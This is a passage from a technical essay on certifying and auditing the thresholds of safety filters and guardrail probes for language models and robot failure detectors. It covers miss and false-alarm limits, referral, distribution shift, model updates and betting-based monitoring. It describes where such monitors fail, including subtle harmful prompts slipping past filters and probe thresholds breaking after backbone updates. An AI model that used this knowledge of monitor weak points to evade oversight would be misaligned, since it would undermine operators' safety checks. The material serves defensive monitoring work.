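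With a 5% miss limit and nine harmful examples, the false-alarm rate is at least 50%. This lower bound falls to zero at 19 examples, so it doesn't restrict the running example, where the overlap between the scores matters far more. But with 400 harmful examples and a miss limit of 0.01%, the false-alarm rate is at least 96%.

The proof assumes that the examples and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, and that the rule uses only the ranking of the scores. In the supplement to the original conference paper, Luo and colleagues argue that any rule with a distribution-free guarantee should have this form, but they don't prove it. The journal version presents the extension to all rules as a conjecture.

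A slightly weaker bound holds for every rule when the examples are independent. Suppose copies of any input $x$ are added to the real harmful population until they make up $1/(T+1)$ of the mixture. With probability at least $1/e$, all $T$ calibration examples come from the real population. The next harmful input is $x$ with probability at least $1/(T+1)$. If the rule passes $x$ with probability $q$ when calibrated on examples from the real population, its miss rate on the mixture is therefore at least $q/(e(T+1))$. A distribution-free guarantee covers the mixture too, so $q$ is at most $e(T+1)\epsilon$. This limit applies to every harmless input, so the false-alarm rate is at least $1-e(T+1)\epsilon$. In the last example, that is 89% instead of 96%.

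These bounds apply to guarantees that hold on average over calibration sets. The comparable limit for the scan's stronger guarantee is a minimum of 72 harmful examples. With fewer, even a filter that misses none of them fails certification.

### More data, a better classifier or looser limits

How much extra data the operator needs depends on the gap between the true rate and the limit, and halving that gap roughly quadruples the total required. A filter with a true miss rate of 3% needs about 800 harmful examples to have an 80% chance of passing the 5% miss test at the 2.5% level. With a true miss rate of 4% it needs about 3,500, and with 4.5% about 14,500.

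Testing again after collecting more data gives a bad threshold another chance to pass, so an operator who expects to test twice should split the 5% between the two tests before running the first.

If no threshold can work, the operator needs a better score. A second classifier can help, provided its mistakes differ from those of the existing one. Under the normal model, the best combination of two scores, each with separation $d$ and with correlation $\rho$ within each class, has a separation of

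$$d\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}.$$

Combining two independent scores, each with a separation of 3, gives a score with a separation of 4.24, which is enough for a good chance of certification. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.5, the combined separation is 3.46, and no threshold on the combined score meets both limits.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* used a separate signal for each of its two errors. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this policy met both limits with a certified coverage of 75%, compared with 31% when it used answer confidence alone.

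The operator has to develop the new classifier on data outside the calibration set. If they read the missed calibration prompts and train the classifier to catch them, they have turned that set into training data and need a new calibration set for the test.

Looser limits are sometimes reasonable, for instance if the operator set the original ones without knowing what classifiers can achieve. But the operator shouldn't choose new limits because the data happen to meet them. Planning a fallback in advance avoids this. For example, the operator could assign a failure probability of 4% to the limits of 5% and 2%, and reserve 1% for fallback limits of 8% and 3%.

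In the running example, adding this fallback doesn't make the original limits harder to certify. Their tests each use a 2% significance level instead of 2.5%, but still allow 11 misses and 27 false alarms. The fallback tests each use a 0.5% level and allow 18 misses and 40 false alarms. A weaker filter with 15 misses and 30 false alarms would be certified for the looser limits. The total chance of a false certificate stays at or below 5%.

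### Referring uncertain inputs

The operator can also keep the classifier and the limits but stop requiring the classifier to decide every input. The filter then has two thresholds, $a \le b$. It passes an input that scores below $a$, flags one that scores at or above $b$, and refers anything in between to a person or a slower model.

There are two ways to count errors when some inputs get no decision. Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, count them over the whole class, so the miss rate is the share of all harmful inputs that the filter passes. A referred input doesn't count as an error. Each limit then determines one threshold, and the operator can calibrate them separately:

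1. Scan upward using the harmful examples, at the 2.5% level, to find the highest $a$ that meets the miss limit.
2. Scan downward using the harmless examples, at the 2.5% level, to find the lowest $b$ that meets the false-alarm limit.
3. If $a < b$, refer the inputs between them. If not, no referral is necessary, and any single threshold from $b$ to $a$ will do.

The fixed-sequence proof applies to each scan, so both limits hold with probability at least 95%. This procedure has no final test that could fail, unlike the search for one threshold.

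The alternative is to count errors only among the inputs that get a decision. Rava and Gang call these *selective error rates*:

$$\text{miss}_{\text{sel}} = \frac{P(s<a \mid \text{harmful})}{P(s<a \text{ or } s\ge b \mid \text{harmful})}, \qquad
\text{fa}_{\text{sel}} = \frac{P(s\ge b \mid \text{harmless})}{P(s<a \text{ or } s\ge b \mid \text{harmless})}.$$

One objection to whole-class error rates is that they can be low merely because the rule seldom decides. A filter that passes 5% of harmful inputs and refers the other 95% has a whole-class miss rate of 5%, but its selective miss rate is 100% because every decision it makes on a harmful input is wrong.

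For a classifier with a separation of 3, a single threshold with a 2% false-alarm rate misses 17.2% of harmful inputs. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives a formula for the least referral that could bring such a rate down when only decided inputs count. If a rule has an error rate $\mu$ before any referral, and the limit on its errors among decided inputs is $\alpha$, it must refer at least a share $(\mu-\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$, even if it refers nothing but its own mistakes. Here that is 12.8% of harmful inputs. With a whole-class limit, the least possible share is $\mu-\alpha$, or 12.2%. The normal model gives these referral rates:

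| Rule | Harmless inputs referred | Harmful inputs referred |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-class limits, distributions known | 6.8% | 12.2% |
| Whole-class limits, typical result with 400 and 2,000 examples | 12.6% | 18.8% |
| Selective limits, distributions known | 8.1% | 13.8% |

In live use, most referred inputs would be harmless. Even 6.8% of harmless traffic is about 68,000 referrals per million inputs, far too many for a team that can read 5,000. At this separation, referral makes sense only if a slower model does most of the reviewing.

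Collecting more calibration data reduces the extra referrals slowly. For rules learned from $n$ examples, Kalan and colleagues prove that the excess over the best possible referral rate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, ignoring logarithmic factors. No method does better in the worst case, so halving the excess takes about four times as much data.

### Neyman-Pearson classification with indecisions

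Selective errors are harder to calibrate than whole-class errors because each depends on both thresholds. If the pair of thresholds is fixed in advance, the exact binomial test still works, using the number of decided examples instead of the class size. But a calibration set with 2,400 distinct scores gives nearly three million pairs to search. Rava and Gang's method, *Neyman-Pearson classification with indecisions* (NPI), searches all of them without correcting for how many there are.

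For a pair that makes $e$ errors and $k$ correct decisions in one class, NPI computes

$$B=\frac{\int_0^{\alpha} r^{e}\,(1-r)^{k}\,dr}{\alpha^{\,e+1}\,(1-\alpha)^{k}}.$$

The likelihood of the counts is proportional to $r^e(1-r)^k$ at an error rate of $r$, and to $\alpha^e(1-\alpha)^k$ at the limit $\alpha$. $B$ is the average of the first likelihood over all rates below the limit, divided by the second, so a high value is evidence that the pair meets the limit. The pair passes if $B$ exceeds a critical value $c$ in both classes.

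To prove that this is safe, Rava and Gang compare every bad pair with a single random sequence. For harmful inputs, the argument runs as follows:

1. Toss a coin that lands on "error" with probability $\alpha$, once for each harmful example, and compute $B$ after every toss. Its expected value after the next toss equals its current value, because $\alpha\cdot\frac r\alpha+(1-\alpha)\cdot\frac{1-r}{1-\alpha}=1$. A process with this property is a *martingale*. This one starts at 1, so by Ville's inequality it ever exceeds $c$ with probability at most $1/c$. NPI calculates the probability exactly, which allows a smaller $c$.
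2. Put the harmful calibration examples in an order that behaves like these tosses. Start at both ends of the harmful score distribution and move inward, so that the lower and upper tails always contain population shares in the ratio $\alpha$ to $1-\alpha$. Each example reached from below counts as an error and each one reached from above as correct. The operator can't see this order, but only the proof needs it.
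3. Take a pair that breaks the miss limit, and let $v$ be the share of harmful inputs it flags. When the upper tail has grown to $v$, the lower tail is still smaller than the share the pair passes. The order therefore reaches all the correctly flagged examples before any referred one. If the pair decides $m$ examples, $k$ of them correctly, those $k$ are among the first $m$ in the order. The first $m$ then include at most $m-k$ errors, which is the number the pair itself makes.
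4. The pair's value of $B$ is therefore no higher than the sequence's value after $m$ tosses. If any bad pair passes, the sequence must have exceeded $c$ at some point.

The last step covers every bad pair at once, so adding more pairs doesn't raise the probability of a false pass. With 2.53% for each class and independent samples, the probability that all passing pairs meet both selective limits is at least 95%.

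NPI then takes the highest $a$ and the lowest $b$ among the passing pairs. If the two cross, it uses a single threshold and refers nothing. The resulting rule also passes, and it decides every input that any other passing pair decides. If no pair passes, the filter refers everything.

As with the scan, trying several classifiers on the same calibration set, or several pairs of limits, needs a further correction.

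### How much NPI leaves undecided

Rava and Gang compared NPI with two versions of Learn-then-Test. One used Holm's correction, and the other learned a fixed sequence from the training data. The simulations used limits of 10% on both selective errors, a failure probability of 5%, and 5,000 repetitions of each setting. The table gives the average share of inputs left undecided, together with results on two real datasets:

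| Data | Limit on each error | Ideal rule | NPI | Fixed sequence | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal scores, separation 2 | 10% | 19.4% | 42.2% | 42.6% | 69.2% |
| Normal scores, separation 3 | 10% | 0% | 1.7% | 1.4% | 5.9% |
| Rings, separation 1 | 10% | 0% | 20.1% | 77.6% | 99.9% |
| Rings, separation 1.2 | 10% | 0% | 12.9% | 35.8% | 93.2% |
| COMPAS | 25% | unknown | 64.0% | 79.0% | 74.2% |
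| COMPAS | 30% | unknown | 35.5% | 42.8% | 40.9% |
| Credit-card default | 20% | unknown | 58.7% | 100% | 64.2% |

For normally distributed scores with a separation of 2, the overlap between the classes accounts for 19.4 percentage points of NPI's undecided rate. Nearly all of the other 22.8 points come from having only 500 calibration examples per class.

In the ring simulations, points from one class lie in a ring around the other class. At separations of 1 and 1.2 the classes don't overlap, so a perfect classifier would decide every input correctly. All the indecision comes from an imperfect score and calibrating on only 100 examples per class. As with the credit-card defaults, the fixed sequence also did worse because the order it learned on the training data was poor.

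NPI broke at least one limit in at most 0.50% of repetitions with normal scores and 0.54% with rings. The highest rates for the fixed sequence were 0.66% with normal scores and 0.20% with rings, and the version with Holm's correction never broke a limit. A competing method that only required observed errors to be within their targets decided more inputs but broke a limit in 35.5% to 77.3% of repetitions, depending on the setting.

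NPI is still conservative, with violation rates about a tenth of the 5% it allows. Its critical value accounts for every bad pair, including those that fail the other class's test and those NPI would never select. At a separation of 2, the chance that some bad pair passes one class's test is 2.52%, but the selected pair exceeded the two limits only 0.10% and 0.22% of the time.

The COMPAS data show whether each of 6,172 people in Florida had a recorded offence within two years. Rava and Gang split the data at random 1,000 times, using 4,000 people for calibration each time. At the 25% limit, the fixed sequence made no decisions in 342 of the splits, compared with one for NPI. In 95% of the splits, each of NPI's selective errors on the test data was below 24.7%. At a 20% limit, NPI left 95.8% of people undecided and made no decisions in 570 splits.

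These comparisons may favour NPI slightly, because Rava and Gang used exploratory analyses of the same datasets to choose models and sample sizes. They chose the credit-card model partly by how well NPI performed with it. Even so, NPI made no decisions on that dataset with a 5% limit and 10,000 calibration examples, so referral can't make strict limits practical when the score is weak.

### Referral needs its own limit

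A filter can meet both selective limits while referring almost every difficult input to a reviewer. If it refers 980 of 1,000 harmful inputs, flags 19 and passes one, its selective miss rate is 5% (one of the 20 inputs it decided itself) and its whole-class miss rate is 0.1%. Both figures look good, but the reviewer still has to judge 98% of the harmful inputs.

The miss rate of the whole system depends on what the reviewer misses. If the filter refers a share $q$ of harmful inputs and the reviewer misses a share $r$ of those, then

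$$\text{overall miss rate} = (1-q)\,\text{miss}_{\text{sel}} + q\,r.$$

With a selective miss rate of 5%, the overall miss rate stays within 5% only if the reviewer also misses at most 5% of the harmful inputs referred for review, which are the ones the classifier found hardest. In the normal example with selective limits, the filter refers 13.8% of harmful inputs, and a reviewer who misses a fifth of them raises the overall miss rate to 7.1%. Whole-class limits leave even less room for reviewer error, because the filter's own misses may already amount to 5% of all harmful inputs.

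Referring every input when the test fails doesn't guarantee a low error rate when it passes. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with a 20% error limit and a model that is wrong on 40% of inputs. The test passes if the model gets twenty answers right in a row, which happens in about one in 27,000 calibration sets. The system therefore almost never answers, but its answers are still wrong 40% of the time when it does.

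The certificate can include a limit on referral. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) certifies three quantities together: the average loss on accepted inputs, the share of inputs the system accepts, and the system's utility, which rewards accepted inputs and penalizes each abstention. The operator sets a maximum $\alpha$ for the average loss and a minimum $\pi_{\min}$ for the share accepted.

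The loss on accepted inputs is a ratio, but a simple rewriting turns the limit into one on an average. If $A$ is 1 for an accepted input and 0 otherwise, and $L$ is the loss, then

$$E[L \mid A=1] \le \alpha \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad E[A(L-\alpha)] \le 0,$$

provided the system accepts something. Yu and Liu bound this average using its observed variance, and bound acceptance from below with a Clopper-Pearson bound. They apply a Bonferroni correction over the $m$ pairs of thresholds. Among the pairs that satisfy both requirements, the procedure returns the one with the highest lower bound on utility. If there are none, it returns "infeasible".

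The theorem requires at least $32\ln(32m/\delta)/\pi_{\min}$ certification examples, or about 32,000 with $m = 35$ pairs, $\delta = 5\%$ and a minimum acceptance rate $\pi_{\min}$ of 1%. A lower minimum requires more data because only accepted examples provide information about the loss, and fewer may be accepted.

On photographs from COCO, Yu and Liu limited the average share of mislabelled pixels to 10% and required the system to accept at least 10% of images. With 4,000 certification images, the procedure found a valid pair in 29 of 30 random splits and accepted a median of 22.1% of images. A method based on Hoeffding's inequality found none. On another collection, ADE20K, they had 1,500 certification images, fewer than the 2,712 the theorem requires, and the Hoeffding method did better.

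The certificate pools all inputs, which is a serious weakness for a safety filter. If one input in 1,000 is harmful, a filter could refer every harmful input and still accept 99.9% of traffic. The operator therefore needs separate referral limits for harmful and harmless inputs. Unlabelled traffic is enough to check the harmless limit, since nearly all of it is harmless. Checking the harmful limit requires labelled examples. If the operator searched for the thresholds on the calibration set, the check also needs either fresh examples or a bound that covers the search.

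## Checking whether the certificate holds in use

A certificate covers inputs from the same source as the calibration set. In use, the filter also receives other inputs, and its operator may change the underlying model. Few studies have measured how well the limits on both error rates hold under these conditions.

### A failure detector for robots

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides a direct test in robotics. It introduces VLA-TuG, a small network that uses the internal activations of a robot's control model to score how likely the robot is to fail its task. The detector raises an alarm the first time this score reaches a threshold. Any alarm during a successful attempt is a false alarm. A failed attempt counts as a miss unless the alarm comes by the time the failure becomes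 apparent. Each attempt counts once, so checking the score repeatedly during an attempt needs no multiple-testing correction.

They set some simulated tasks aside and split the attempts at the remaining tasks into 65% for training, 15% for choosing the version of the network, 10% for calibration and 10% for evaluation. They did this 14 times, and each calibration set had 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures.

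To choose the threshold, they used Learn-then-Test with $\delta$ at 10%. Each of 181 thresholds got an exact binomial p-value for each limit, and the larger of the two counted. They tested the thresholds in order from 40 starting points, at a level of 0.25% each. For each false-alarm limit, they report the strictest miss limit that the procedure could certify in at least half of the runs:

| False-alarm limit | Miss limit | Certified runs (of 14) | False-alarm limit held, unseen tasks | Miss limit held, unseen tasks | Average false-alarm rate, familiar and unseen tasks |
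|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 85% | 7 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 5.3%, 9.8% |
| 20% | 65% | 7 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 10.4%, 15.5% |
| 25% | 65% | 8 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 12.4%, 22.7% |
| 30% | 55% | 7 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 15.2%, 24.5% |
| 40% | 45% | 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 24.1%, 43.3% |
| 50% | 35% | 10 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 31.1%, 59.2% |

On new attempts at familiar tasks, both limits held in every certified run. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of certified runs and the miss limit in 57% to 90%. The study doesn't report how often both limits held in the same run on unseen tasks. At the 20% false-alarm limit, both could have held in two to four of the seven runs.

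The procedure returned an empty result in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs at these limits, and in all 14 at a false-alarm limit of 10%, partly because of the choice of test. A scan for misses followed by one false-alarm test would have been valid here, and would have tested each limit at the 5% level instead of the 0.25% level. With 80 successes, a 10% limit allows one false alarm at the 0.25% level and three at the 5% level.

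### How strong the robot evidence is

Podolinsky and colleagues compared their thresholds with two methods that limit only false alarms. For false-alarm limits from 15% to 50%, max-conformal calibration met the limit in 57% to 71% of runs on familiar tasks and in 0% to 21% on unseen ones. Functional conformal calibration, whose threshold varies during the attempt, met it in 50% to 79% of runs on familiar tasks and in 0% to 29% on unseen ones.

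These figures are less serious than they look, because max-conformal calibration controls the false-alarm rate only on average over calibration sets. The rate should therefore exceed its limit in nearly half of runs, even on familiar tasks.

The margin built into Learn-then-Test may also explain most of its advantage on unseen tasks. With a 20% limit, its false-alarm rate averaged 10.4% on familiar tasks and 15.5% on unseen ones, and it caught 58.1% and 37.0% of failures in time. Max-conformal calibration with a 10% limit had similar results. Its false-alarm rates were 9.3% and 15.6%, and it caught 53.4% and 35.3% of failures in time. A one-sided method with a stricter limit would therefore have done about as well on average, though it would not have shown which runs couldn't support the miss limit.

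The perfect record on familiar tasks is weak evidence because it covers only seven certified runs. If each certificate had a 10% chance of being false, all seven would still hold 48% of the time. The certified runs are also a selected group, in which the detector did well on the calibration set, while the figures for the one-sided methods cover all 14 runs. The number of empty results partly reflects how Podolinsky and colleagues chose each miss limit, which they set so that at least half of the runs would pass.

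The unseen tasks provide even less independent evidence. Three runs share one set of these tasks and three others share another, so the 14 runs cover only ten distinct sets.

### A changed mix of inputs

If harmful inputs become more or less common but otherwise stay the same, neither error rate changes, because each is measured within one class. The share of flags that are correct does change. Suppose the true rates at threshold 0.5 in the running example equal the observed ones, 2.75% for misses and 1.2% for false alarms. About 7.5% of flags are then correct if one input in 1,000 is harmful, 14% if two in 1,000 are, and 0.8% if one in 10,000 is. A reviewer could mistake the 0.8% for proof that the filter has broken, although both limits still hold.

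VLA-TuG had this problem too. Podolinsky and colleagues computed a minimum share of correct alarms from the two limits and the share of failures in the calibration set. On unseen tasks, the actual share of correct alarms fell below that minimum in two of ten certified runs at the 40% false-alarm limit. Recomputing the minimum with the unseen tasks' own share of failures fixed both runs. At the 50% limit, the share fell below the minimum in three of ten runs, and recomputing the minimum raised this to four because the false-alarm rate itself was often over its limit.

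A change in the mix of harmful inputs is more serious. Suppose 90% of harmful prompts are blatant and the filter misses 1% of them, while 10% are subtle and it misses 18.5%. The overall miss rate is 2.75%. If the operator adds another filter upstream that removes five-sixths of the blatant prompts, 40% of the remaining harmful prompts are subtle, and the original filter's miss rate rises to 8%. *Conformal Calibration* (Simeone, Park and Zecchin, 2025) describes a similar risk in wireless networks, where applications calibrated separately can conflict when they run together.

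The live flag rate gives almost no warning of a rise in the miss rate. If one input in 1,000 is harmful, a rise from 2.75% to 8% lowers the flag rate by only 0.005 percentage points. A change in harmless traffic is much easier to see, because nearly all flags come from harmless inputs.

### Dependent examples, wrong labels and altered plans

If examples come in groups of $m$ and errors within a group have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the observed error rate grows by a factor of about $1+(m-1)\rho$. For 400 harmful prompts made from 20 originals, with a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 4.8. The set then carries about as much information as 83 independent prompts, too few for the 5% miss test to allow any misses. When this problem is present, errors cluster by source. A random split of the data hides it because versions of the same original land on both sides. Splitting by account or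 original prompt instead lets the operator see whether the results get worse.

Wrong labels do the most harm when the labeller and the filter make the same mistakes. Suppose the filter misses 32 of 400 harmful prompts (8%), and the labeller marks half of those as harmless. The measured miss rate is then 16 out of 384, or 4.2%. To detect this, a second person should label a sample that includes prompts the filter passed, without seeing the filter's decisions or the original labels.

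In the robot study, Google's Gemini model labelled the time of each failure from video. Moving every failure time two seconds later raised VLA-TuG's measure of early detection by only 2.1 to 2.4 points out of 100 on unseen tasks from LIBERO-X, the simulated benchmark used for the 14 runs. With a different control model on another simulated benchmark, the measure rose by 7.5 points. The certificates were not recomputed for this check.

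Labelling standards can also drift after deployment. *Who Drifted* (2026) distinguishes changes in an AI system from changes in the automated judge that grades it by testing the judge on a separate stream of anchor items. An operator can similarly keep a few hundred prompts with settled labels and have the labeller regrade some of them at every audit.

Changing a limit or adding candidates after seeing the results leaves no reliable trace in the data. Certificates that always barely pass and then fail on fresh samples are a warning sign, but checking for such changes requires a dated record of the limits and candidates. *ShiftGuard* fixed its list of thresholds using separate data before anyone used the calibration labels.

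### An update to the underlying model

Many filters use the internal activations of a language model, and they can break when someone updates that model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied linear classifiers of this kind, called probes. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with a later version without changing the probe or threshold.

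The main comparison covered 18 combinations of a model update and a dataset. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine. In the other nine, chosen by a rule fixed before scoring, it at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The second group is the better guide to how often such changes happen, because no written rule governed the choice of updates in the first. The groups also differed in the kind of update and the prompt format, so the gap between their results can't be attributed to a single cause.

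The false-alarm rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when Mistral-7B went from its base to its instruction-tuned version. After a later Mistral update, the false-alarm rate fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value, but the share of harmful prompts caught also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%.

The area under the ROC curve changed by at most 0.0058 in these 18 cases. Shifting all the scores by the same amount can move many prompts across the threshold without changing their ranking, and therefore without changing the area. Shire and Kim could account for most of the change in false alarms using only the mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores after the update.

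Running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and counting how many cross the threshold is a far better check than looking at the ranking. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and model layer, this count detected 93.6% of the cases where the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, while a check based on ranking detected 1.9%. The count also correctly cleared 88.6% of the other cases.

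Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target, but it didn't always restore detection. In the case where the false-alarm rate had risen most, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the reset.

This reset puts the observed rate at the target with no margin, so it gives no high-probability guarantee. An operator who kept the full labelled calibration set can instead run all 2,400 prompts through the new model and repeat the certification test, as long as nobody used those prompts to train or choose the update.

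Resetting the threshold on live traffic is risky when the share of harmful prompts changes. One repair set the new threshold to keep the flagged share of traffic the same before and after the update. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% between the two samples, the new threshold was too high, and detection on one dataset fell to between 20.5% and 22.9%.

### An audit procedure

The following audit uses the same sample sizes as the running example:

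1. Write down the threshold, the two limits, the sample sizes and the rule for withdrawing the threshold before collecting anything.
2. Collect 400 recent harmful prompts and 2,000 recent harmless ones, at most one per account. Label them without looking at the filter's decisions.
3. Compute exact lower and upper confidence bounds for both error rates.
4. Withdraw the threshold if either lower bound, at 97.5% confidence, is above its limit. That happens at 30 misses or 54 false alarms.
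5. Renew the certificate if both upper bounds, at 95% confidence, are within their limits. That allows at most 12 misses and 29 false alarms.
6. For any other result, follow a plan chosen in advance, such as collecting more examples or referring more inputs until the next audit.

The withdrawal rule has at most a 5% chance of withdrawing a threshold that meets both limits. It can still leave a bad threshold in place. If the true miss rate has risen to 8%, the audit finds 30 or more misses only about two-thirds of the time. At 10%, it does so 96% of the time.

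An operator could be stricter and withdraw any threshold whose certificate an audit fails to renew. This makes sense only if withdrawal has few downsides, because a threshold with true rates of 2.75% and 1.2% would be withdrawn in 40% of audits.

Some monitoring methods compare the current error with the original error rather than with a fixed limit. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes an alarm that goes off when a lower bound on the average error since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the original error plus a tolerance. In the running example, the original upper bound on the miss rate is 4.5%, so a tolerance of half a percentage point sets the alarm level at the 5% limit. The average since deployment rises slowly if the filter worked well for months before it failed.

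### Finding misses in traffic that the filter passed

Reviewing flagged inputs reveals false alarms but not misses, so the operator also has to sample inputs that the filter passed. With one harmful input in 1,000 and a 2.75% miss rate, only about one passed input in 36,000 is harmful, so random sampling takes a lot of work. Even if reviewers found no harmful inputs, they would have to read about 58,000 passed ones to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5%.

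It helps to sample more heavily just below the threshold. In the running example, 5 of the 11 misses at the threshold 0.5 score between 0.3 and 0.5, but only 2.3% of harmless prompts do. In live traffic, about one input in 1,800 in that band would be harmful. To estimate the share of all traffic that is harmful and missed, the operator weights each miss found by the inverse of its chance of selection:

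$$\widehat M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{misses found}} \frac{1}{q(s_i)},$$

where $N$ is the number of inputs in the period and $q(s)$ is the chance of reviewing a passed input with score $s$. This chance must be above zero for every score. An attack that scores near zero is exactly what the audit needs to find, and a sample taken only from just below the threshold would never include it.

An automated judge can label many more passed inputs than people can. Farzaneh and Simeone describe *prediction-powered inference*, which uses a small set of human labels to correct the judge's bias. It takes the average error on the large sample, as labeled by the judge, and adds the average difference between the human and judge results on the small one. The estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the judge is, and it is less noisy than one from human labels alone if the judge and the humans usually agree.

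I think this correction helps less than it seems to when misses are rare. If one passed input in 36,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 human-labelled inputs will almost never contain one, so it provides very little information about harmful inputs that both the filter and the judge miss.

### Why repeated audits need an error budget

If an operator audits a good threshold every week, with a 5% chance of wrongly withdrawing it each time, the chance of doing so at least once in a year could be 93%. Weekly renewal tests have the reverse problem, because a bad threshold will eventually pass one by luck.

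One remedy is to divide the error probability among the planned audits. With a total of 5% over 52 weekly audits, each of the two limits gets about 0.05% per audit, and the certificate is then withdrawn at 37 misses instead of 30. If the miss rate rises to 8%, the chance that any one weekly audit detects the rise falls from about two-thirds to about one-fifth.

In *Who Drifted*, a repeated rolling test without such a budget raised a false alarm in 75% and 67% of streams where nothing had changed, on the study's two datasets. A standard change detector, calibrated to avoid this, raised one in only 8% and 3%, but it detected a slight real increase in the judge's leniency in just 8% and 40% of streams. The study's own method, based on e-values, kept false alarms within its budget and detected changes sooner.

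### Betting against the limit

An *e-value* is a non-negative number, computed from data, whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. E-values from successive batches can be multiplied, which makes them suitable for repeated checks.

They are easiest to understand as bets. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, start with one unit of money and bet that the filter breaks its limit. Let $z_i$ be 1 if the filter misses the $i$-th harmful prompt and 0 if it catches it. The wealth after $n$ prompts is

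$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda_i(z_i-\alpha)\big),$$

where the stake $\lambda_i$ can depend only on earlier prompts and must be small enough that wealth can't go negative. If the miss rate is always within $\alpha$, each factor is at most 1 on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that wealth ever reaches $1/\delta$ is then at most $\delta$. The operator can look after every prompt and withdraw the threshold as soon as wealth reaches that level.

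In the running example, each limit gets 2.5%, so the certificate is withdrawn if wealth reaches 40. A stake of 1.05 doubles the wealth on each miss and multiplies it by 0.947 on each catch. If the miss rate jumps to 10% when monitoring begins, wealth reaches 40 after about 190 harmful prompts on average.

A badly chosen stake can make the monitor useless. With the same stake and a true miss rate of 7%, wealth shrinks on average even though the filter is over its limit. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the evidence drifts towards a false null hypothesis because the bettor expected a much larger effect. Dividing the initial money among several stakes, or adjusting the stake using past results, addresses this problem.

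Wealth also falls while the filter is working well. After 400 prompts with 11 misses, wealth at a stake of 1.05 is less than two millionths of a unit. If the miss rate then rises to 10%, wealth takes about 840 more prompts to reach 40. The operator can avoid most of this delay by restarting the bet every three months, with a quarter of the error budget each time. Wealth then has to reach 160, which takes about 260 prompts if the miss rate rises just after a restart.

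Sequential tests with more complicated bets can lose the guarantee. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested one that estimates the score distribution at each step of a model's answer. In experiments with a Mistral model, its false-alarm rate exceeded limits of 5% and 10%. The bet on simple misses doesn't require estimating the score distribution.

### Adaptive Learn-then-Test

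The same bets, turned round, can certify a threshold. The null hypothesis is now that the miss rate exceeds its limit, and each factor is $1+\mu_i(\alpha-z_i)$, so wealth grows when the filter catches a harmful prompt. Zecchin, Park and Simeone (2025), in *Adaptive Learn-then-Test*, use this to certify settings while the data are still arriving:

1. Start a separate bet for each candidate setting.
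2. In each round, choose which candidates to test, using any results so far.
3. Run those candidates on new examples and update their wealth.
4. Convert each candidate's highest wealth so far into a p-value by taking its inverse, and apply a multiple-testing correction.
5. Stop when enough candidates have passed, or when the budget for testing runs out.

The resulting p-values are valid no matter when the operator stops, so the final certificate has the same guarantee as ordinary Learn-then-Test. A poor rule for choosing candidates only slows the search.

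Farzaneh and Simeone tried the method on 20 configurations of a wireless scheduler, where each test required a full simulation. Concentrating on the most promising candidates took about 335 rounds to find half as many reliable configurations as random selection found in 2,000 rounds. Both approaches used a Bonferroni correction.

When candidate safety filters differ only in their threshold, choosing which candidates to test helps less, because one labelled prompt and its score update the evidence for every threshold at once. Stopping early still helps. With limits on both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, each threshold needs one bet on misses and another on false alarms.

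For a single threshold, the operator can also avoid the Bonferroni correction. If every threshold uses the same stakes, a lower threshold always has at least as much wealth in the miss bet, because lowering the threshold never makes the filter miss more. The opposite holds for false alarms. The proof for the upward scan therefore holds at every look, and a threshold passes once its wealth has reached 40 in both bets, however many thresholds are on the list.

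Being able to stop at any time reduces the test's power somewhat. With 11 misses in 400 prompts, the exact test of the threshold 0.5 gives a p-value of 0.019. Even the best constant stake, chosen in hindsight, would end with a wealth of only 12.5, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.08. At the same miss rate, it would take about 475 prompts to reach the wealth of 20 that a 5% test requires. Larger stakes don't solve this. With the largest possible stake, 59 catches in a row are enough, as in the exact test, but a single miss reduces the wealth to zero.

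Certification by betting requires the examples to keep coming from the same distribution, but the withdrawal bet doesn't, because its null hypothesis is only that the limit holds at every moment. Timans and colleagues warn that their guarantee covers each threshold over time but not a choice among thresholds. If an alarm withdraws the threshold 0.5, the operator can switch to another threshold only if that one has its own certificate, since the absence of an alarm doesn't show that a threshold meets its limits.
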